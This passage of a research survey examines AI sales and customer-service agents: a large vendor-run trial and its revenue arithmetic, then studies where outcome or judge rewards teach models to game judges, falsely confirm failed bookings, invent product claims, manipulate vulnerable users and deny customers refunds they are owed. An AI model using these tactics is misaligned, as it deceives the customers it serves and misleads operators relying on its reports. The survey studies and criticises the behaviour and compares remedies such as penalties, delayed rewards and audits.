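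In both experiments, the participants had already agreed to choose a book or a fund, and the agent only influenced which one. The experiments show that general models can steer a choice without special sales training. They don't test whether an agent can get people to spend money they would otherwise have kept, which a shop also needs to know to judge whether the agent increases its sales.

### The Javo trial

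In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a much larger trial on real websites. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells the agent, Javo, so the results need more scrutiny than those of an independent trial.

Javo is a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It first learned to imitate the sellers' replies. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of replies from similar points in different conversations, favouring those that came before progress, such as a booking, over those that came before the customer stalled or left. The training therefore takes into account what happened in the conversation, unlike in AI-Salesman, where the reward ignored whether the customer bought anything. But a reply can still be favoured because the customer was already likely to buy.

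The trial ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites, including shops, hotels and financial advisers. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on 20 of the sites, to the site's own staff. The two AI agents had the same chat window, product data, tools and company rules, and both identified themselves as AI. The GPT-5.2 agent also got instructions on selling written by an experienced sales trainer.

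In the table, "engaged" visitors are those who sent at least one message, and conversion means an order, a booking or a qualified sales lead.

| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion of engaged visitors | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6% |
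| Human staff | Conversion of engaged visitors | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0% |

On the staffed sites, Javo converted 11.26 percent of the visitors who chatted with it, and the human staff 11.20 percent. Customers rated the two almost equally. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with a person. The two groups of visitors may not have been quite comparable, though. 5.8 percent of visitors wrote to the human staff, while 8.1 percent wrote to Javo across all sites. Those who chose to write to a person may have been either more or less ready to buy than those who wrote to Javo.

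Another language model labelled the conversations for four sales behaviours. These figures are percentages of conversations with engaged visitors:

| Behaviour | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82 | 61 | 81 |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78 | 58 | 72 |
| Resolved an objection | 60 | 39 | 57 |
| Proposed a specific next step | 88 | 68 | 78 |

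GPT-5.2 had explicit instructions to do most of these things, but did them much less often than Javo. This fits the earlier evidence that a prompt doesn't reliably make a general model ask questions and pursue a goal. But the trial didn't vary the behaviours separately, so it can't show which of them led to more sales.

Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product claims, to admit that it was an AI, and to hand the customer over to a person on request. Tannenbaum tested a version trained without these examples on SalesLLM in English, with CustomerLM as the customer, and on τ-bench's retail tasks.

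| Version | SalesLLM score | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Javo after imitation only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Complete Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Javo without examples of limits | 7.13 | 58% |

Leaving out the examples raised the sales score by only 0.12, which could be chance, but reduced the share of customer-service tasks the model completed by 15 percentage points. This version did worse on those tasks than the untrained model. An operator who chose between versions by sales score alone would pick the one that is worse at completing tasks under company rules.

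### Checking the revenue figures

Together, the two revenue results oddly imply that a site would earn about 6 percent less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent. If a site without an agent earns $100, the same site with Javo earns $110. Javo also earned 16.9 percent more than GPT-5.2, so the site with GPT-5.2 would earn $110 / 1.169, or about $94.

A bad agent can lose sales, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true loss could be close to zero. But both agents had the same chat window and greeting, so any difference in revenue they caused had to come from the 8 percent of visitors who wrote to them. If these visitors bought 21.6 percent more often with Javo and spent the same amount per order, they would have to account for 78 percent (16.9 / 21.6) of all revenue in the GPT-5.2 group to produce the reported difference.

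They probably accounted for much less. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2 percent of all visitors and 8 percent of engaged visitors would buy. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 visitors in the GPT-5.2 group. For Javo, it raises the engaged visitors' orders by 21.6 percent. It sets the total without an agent so that Javo's total is 10 percent higher. The calculation assumes that all orders have the same value and that the agents don't affect visitors who never write to them.

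| Group | Orders from engaged visitors | Orders from other visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 58 | 155 | 213 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65 | 155 | 220 |
| Javo | 79 | 155 | 234 |

(Without an agent, the "engaged" visitors are those who would have written to one.)

On these assumptions, the engaged visitors can account for the whole 10 percent gain over no agent only if Javo makes them place about 36 percent more orders than they otherwise would, which is a large but not impossible effect. Tannenbaum also divides the 10 percent gain by the 8 percent of visitors who engaged to get an illustrative figure of 124 percent, but warns that it isn't a causal estimate. It would be right only if people who open a chat would otherwise buy no more than the average visitor, and they are probably much more likely to buy.

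The 16.9 percent gain over GPT-5.2 is harder to explain, because the table shows Javo getting only about 6 percent more orders. Using the higher conversion rate from the staffed sites raises this to only about 7 percent. To reach 16.9 percent, Javo's engaged customers would have to spend about 30 percent more per order than GPT-5.2's. That seems unlikely, because Javo raised revenue by 10.0 percent and conversion by 8.0 percent compared with no agent, so the average order hardly changed in value. Before the trial, Tannenbaum expected Javo to bring in only 1 to 4 percent more revenue than GPT-5.2.

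The 16.9 percent figure is therefore the least credible of the main results. The other two are compatible and suggest that GPT-5.2 earned slightly more than having no agent would have. The discrepancy could come from an error in the revenue data or an unusual mix of websites, since the estimates are averages across sites and the planning assumptions may be wrong for many of them.

The trial has other limitations. Tannenbaum doesn't claim any independent statistical review or public registration of the study. The plan allowed Javo to fall short of human staff by up to 10 percent and still count as about equally good, but the reported results use a limit of 7 percent. Javo passed under either limit. Many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies, and the trial favoured businesses whose customers ask a lot of questions. An independent group would need to repeat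 the trial before an operator could rely on gains of this size.

### Why the trials point in different directions

These trials compared AI with different baselines, so their results on whether it can sell may not conflict. The retailer's chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent compared with no service, but it was only about as good as human staff. Choi and colleagues found AI callers much worse than trained people, but didn't compare them with making no calls. Automated reminders can reduce serious payment delays, so the AI callers may well have recovered money the lender would otherwise have lost.

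The tasks also differed. The retailer's customers had asked about a product and might have needed only a quick, correct answer to buy it. The borrowers had to give up money and got nothing new in return. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. In the comparison of small debts, the AI callers eventually came within about 2 points of the human callers when the borrowers were the most creditworthy, who perhaps needed only a reminder. The gap remained larger for the least creditworthy borrowers, who probably needed more persuasion.

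The systems were also years apart. A language model can ask why a borrower is unable to pay and adapt to the answer, which a program that sorts replies into seven categories can't do. Even a limited upgrade to the AI debt callers in 2021, mainly to speech recognition and understanding, raised their collections through day 5 by 3 percent of the overdue amount. But human callers then collected about 3 points less on day 6, because the easier borrowers had already paid. The upgraded AI had mostly collected money that human callers would have collected a day or more later.

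Disclosure probably matters less in a website chat than it did on the loan calls of 2019. Javo told visitors that it was AI and still converted 11.26 percent of those who wrote to it on the staffed sites. If disclosure had cut its sales by four fifths, as it did in the older experiment, Javo would have converted more than half of them without disclosure, which is hard to believe. Unlike people who answer an unexpected phone call, website visitors also choose to start the chat after seeing that they would be talking to AI, so anyone who dislikes the idea can ignore it.

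Recognising a machine doesn't always make people hang up, either. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI caller as on a human one. The AI calls failed later, when the borrower had to make a promise and keep it. A language model with a natural voice might get more promises, but it is still unknown whether borrowers would feel bound by them.

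## What outcome rewards teach besides the goal

Most sales trials count an order as a success once the customer has paid, whatever happens to it afterwards. An agent rewarded for paid orders can learn to increase them in ways that don't serve the operator's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

An agent can earn a reward for a conversation that fails the customer. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that some headphones are waterproof, and she buys them for that reason but returns them a week later. The agent earned its reward, but the shop paid for the postage and may have lost a customer. Or suppose an internet provider's agent tells a man to restart his router for the fourth time. He gives up, and the software marks his ticket as resolved because he has stopped writing. Similarly, a traveller might give five stars to an agent that praised all her ideas, including a stay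 at a hotel that closes for the winter.

The measured reward for a reply a can be written as

R(a) = U(a) + E(a)

where U is the value the operator intended and E is the error, the part of the score that doesn't serve the purpose. Random error would average out over many conversations. But some replies reliably score well while doing little good, and training finds them.

Take three ways to answer a question about the headphones. R is the chance of a sale, and U also deducts the cost of returns and lost customers. (The numbers are invented.)

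| Reply | Share before training | R | U | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the description | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask how she will use them | 35% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Claim they are waterproof | 5% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Let training multiply each reply's probability by e^(βR) and rescale the results to add up to 1. A higher β means stronger optimization.

| β | Share of false claims | Average R | Average U |
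|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.78 | −0.11 |

Mild optimization helps, because the agent mostly learns to ask questions. Stronger optimization favours the false claim, and an operator who tracks only sales sees them rise steadily even as the agent starts to lose the operator money. This result depends on the false claim selling better than the best honest reply. If the false claim sold only half the time, training would eventually nearly eliminate it.

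### Gaming the judge

When a judge model supplies the reward, training also reinforces whatever the judge scores too highly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained with a small Qwen judge learned to write very long replies, offer needless reassurance, ask superfluous clarifying questions and repeat recent turns word for word. After a reward term for length was added, the models learned new ways to exploit the judge. These worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

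Training on whole conversations doesn't solve this. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talked to a simulated patient for up to four replies, and its reward was the average score of those replies. It learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one message. Training can therefore make a model that asked too few questions ask too many, if the reward favours replies that look inquisitive over replies that ask useful questions.

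Many of these habits don't involve false statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) sorts them into empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of more serious harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: personal problems, bookings, advice on risky behaviour and political questions.

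In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging drug use or violence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else normal advice. An average over all users would barely change. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration either.

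The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding general safety examples, even until they made up 75 percent of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the agent then did more to steer users away from booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the users' weaknesses themselves, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such users, but not how common they are.

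### Moloch's bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether competition for customers, voters and attention has a similar effect. In the sales task, two copies of a model each wrote a one-paragraph pitch for the same Amazon product, and 20 simulated shoppers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitch. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the shoppers' comments.

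The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent, and how many pitches a judge flagged as misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Gain in win rate | Flagged pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-8B, winning pitches | +0.08 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B, text feedback | +0.52 points | 1.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | – | 2.28% |
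| Llama 3.1 8B, winning pitches | +6.26 points | 2.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text feedback | +5.93 points | 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand, and three checks of the untrained Llama's pitches had already produced rates from 1.76 to 2.54 percent. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most in relative terms even though its sales barely increased, so the rise is hard to explain as a side effect of selling more.

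The effects in the other two settings were larger but less consistent. With text feedback, Llama gained 4.9 points in simulated elections, and the share of its campaign statements with invented figures rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. On social media, Qwen gained 7.5 points, and the share of its posts with invented figures rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama also gained there, but its invented figures became rarer. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average, but invented figures in elections did not change on average.

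All the sellers had instructions to stay true to the product description. One trained model still described a watch case as silicone when the description named no material. Because every seller had the instruction, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied such instructions in text games with five recent models. Telling a model to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

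In a test with people, 56.2 percent of 925 choices favoured the trained Llama's pitches over the untrained model's. The choices came from just 38 people, who weren't spending money, so the result is less certain than it appears. Lying can't be the main reason people preferred the trained model's pitches, because the judge had flagged fewer than 3 percent of them.

### Bargaining for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a stronger link between profit and dishonesty. Their buyer and seller each have a private limit price, and the gap between the two limits is the surplus they can share. For up to six rounds, each sends a message and an offer. A judge rates honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest).

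Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. As a seller, it raised the price by 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain to both sides fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus.

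The trained agents' gains didn't necessarily come from lying. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer lost its advantage. The trained seller closed far fewer deals but still got higher prices on them, because it relied mainly on aggressive offers.

In five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, dishonesty again did not go with higher profit. When one side knew both sides' limits, it scored only about 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, usually because it misled the other side without lying outright, but it got the smaller share of the surplus. The uninformed side opened with tougher offers, partly because it didn't know what the other could afford.

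### What the agent owes each side

An operator may legitimately want an agent to promote its products, but the case is harder when a customer is entitled to something the operator would prefer not to give. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests this in eight areas of customer service, such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the model must correctly state what the customer is owed, so a later denial can't be explained by ignorance. The model then receives either a private business incentive to avoid paying or an explicit instruction to lie.

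The table gives the percentage of conversations with false claims, for simulated customers with a medium level of trust.

| Model | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 37.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2 | 85.9 |

Under the refund incentive, the agent was told to avoid paying by any means available, which comes close to permission to lie. Some models still told the truth, so such pressure doesn't make deception inevitable. Among the 11 models that lied most, the customer's trust hardly affected how often they lied, but their lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time with wary customers and 58 percent with trusting ones.

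OpenAI and Anthropic address this conflict in their published rules. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked a developer's instructions above a user's. By default, the model was not to mislead users. A developer could give it a persona but couldn't have it claim to be human. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' interests. It prohibits manipulation through false urgency and requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

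Both documents allow an airline to restrict its agent to the airline's own flights. Under Anthropic's, the agent could decline to handle a refund but couldn't invent a rule against it. The results for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 show that two models from the same developer can differ widely in how well they resist an instruction to invent such a rule.

Disclosure laws address a narrower problem by helping customers judge the source of advice. California forbids businesses to pass off a bot as human in order to sell something, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy, quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent. But in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive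 after people learned of the bank's interest.

Customers can sometimes protect themselves, but only if they suspect a bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that had a reason to recommend sponsored products. A short request from the user removed the bias in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) instead explores using a neutral model that finds out what both sides want and serves them both.

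### Agents that persuade other agents

A customer may also send her own agent. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three sets of experiments on such encounters at Salesforce, which sells software for business agents.

The first paper placed one or two persuasive agents in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members and ran 4,400 simulations. A single persuader could shift a whole network, because agents it had convinced repeated its argument to others. Adding a second persuader on the opposite side polarised 57.8 percent of GPT-4o agents, about three times the rate with one persuader. Agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2 percent of messages, so an operator reading the logs would miss most of the influence.

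In the second set, a selling agent tried to change a buying agent's choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Images made commercial persuasion about 17 percent more effective than text alone. They also made misinformation more convincing, but a written description of the same misleading image made models more cautious. Safety tests that use only text would miss this weakness.

The third had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. As in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, better information didn't improve bargaining. Sellers who learned the buyer's priorities did worse, and the share of failed deals rose from 13 to 22 percent.

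Agents also mislead each other without being trained to. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails between competing commercial agents were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were short of stock or had just received one. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them.

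El and Zou raise the possibility that training a seller on simulated customers will become more realistic if buying agents become common, because the real customer will also be a model. But the reward would measure what persuades the buyer's agent, which may differ from what the buyer needs.

### Penalties for misleading claims

A penalty can work even if it removes only part of the error. In the headphones example, the false claim scores 0.8 and the best honest reply, the question, scores 0.6. If false claims lose just over 0.2, about a fifth of the full error, training will favour the question.

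Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalise the effect on the listener instead of individual statements. Let φ be the true facts, coded as 0 or 1, and b_t the listener's beliefs after the speaker's t-th message. With n messages, belief misalignment is

(1/n) · (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the errors over all the facts. If a house has no garage and two messages raise the buyer's belief in one from 0.5 to 0.9, that fact contributes 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The measure covers misleading hints as well as lies. It correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, better than the four alternatives tested.

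The researchers then trained a Llama model to persuade a buyer to visit a house. They scored belief misalignment from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PPO, penalty for misleading | 0.40 | 0.11 |

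The paper reports a 77.6 percent reduction in deception compared with the Instruct model and no significant sacrifice in the task, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not explain all of that loss, because KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled good or bad, also reached a task reward of only 0.40 when trained for task reward alone. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced deception less, with almost no loss of task reward.

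Simply telling models to be truthful gave mixed results. Gemma 2 27B's score improved from 0.48 by default to 0.33 (lower is better), but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the instruction scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison.

A penalty for breaking instructions can also accompany better performance. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen seller's share of the available surplus from 31 to 59 percent, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.4. Violations of its instructions fell from 28.7 to 1.7 percent. The reward appears to penalize violations, since it equals the seller's share for GPT-5.4, which committed none, and is lower than that share for models that committed some. The trained seller closed deals on fewer items, 80.6 percent compared with 89.5 percent before training, but earned more from those it sold.

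Customer support needs a reward that discourages both false answers and silence. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) combines precision p, how far the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims, with coverage c, how much of a human employee's reply it reproduces:

F1 = 2pc / (p + c)

An agent that makes one correct claim and omits four others has p = 1 and c = 0.2, for a score of 0.33. An agent that makes four of the five correct claims and adds a false one scores 0.8. The formula discourages evasion but tolerates some false claims. Coverage counts only claims that the agent's own sources support, so copying an employee's mistake does not raise it. The final agent had the lowest hallucination rate of those compared, at 8.6 percent, and gave text answers most often.

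### Waiting for the outcome

Another remedy is to delay the reward until the customer knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping adviser. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,000 for a television when an $800 one would have met her needs gets 0.8.

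When training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The adviser had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then simulated the purchase and showed its result to the evaluator before asking for a rating, and both satisfaction and utility rose. Even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate, the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the adviser said. Both measures also improved in a study with real users.

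A shop can use actual returns instead of simulated ones, but it then has to wait weeks for each reward. Returns also leave out customers who keep a disappointing product because sending it back is too much trouble. Going by the arithmetic in the headphones example, this matters less than it seems, because a partial deduction can be enough. After a support ticket is closed, the operator could check whether the customer contacts the company again about the same fault, but a customer who has given up would still look satisfied.

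### Examples of limits, and audits

Training examples seem to work best when they address the specific misbehavior that the reward encourages. The examples that taught Javo its limits barely reduced its simulated sales score, while Williams and colleagues' general safety data had little effect. In the customer-service test of known entitlements, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which customers received what they were owed. False claims under the business incentive fell from 51 to 40 percent, which is still far too many.

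Training the same model to favour the company didn't clearly increase false claims. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any commercial reward teaches deception, because the untrained model had reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10 percent of its attempts, which left few examples to learn from.

Audits don't reduce goal achievement unless they lead the operator to reject a more profitable agent, but they must cover the right conversations and use the right measures. General safety tests missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, which appeared only in conversations like those in training. Counting lies isn't enough either. After fine-tuning on conversations selected by whether the agent had lied, Llama 3.1 8B lied about as often under the incentive as before. But in a control condition without the incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded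 rose from 41 to about 77 percent. An operator also needs measures such as returns, cancellations, unsupported claims and complaints, which Tannenbaum lists alongside revenue.

### Whether honest selling sells more

Asking what a customer needs and recommending a suitable product can raise sales without deception. The retailer's chatbot in Fang and colleagues' experiments sold more without increasing returns. An outcome reward can therefore teach both useful and dishonest skills, and it favours honesty only where dishonesty hurts the seller's results.

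*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested such costs in a simulated market. Some sellers had only a reputation to protect, while others also offered warranties. With warranties, deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress, and sellers' profits and buyers' benefits were higher than with reputation alone. The protection weakened in a price war, when thin margins reduced the advantage of selling honestly.
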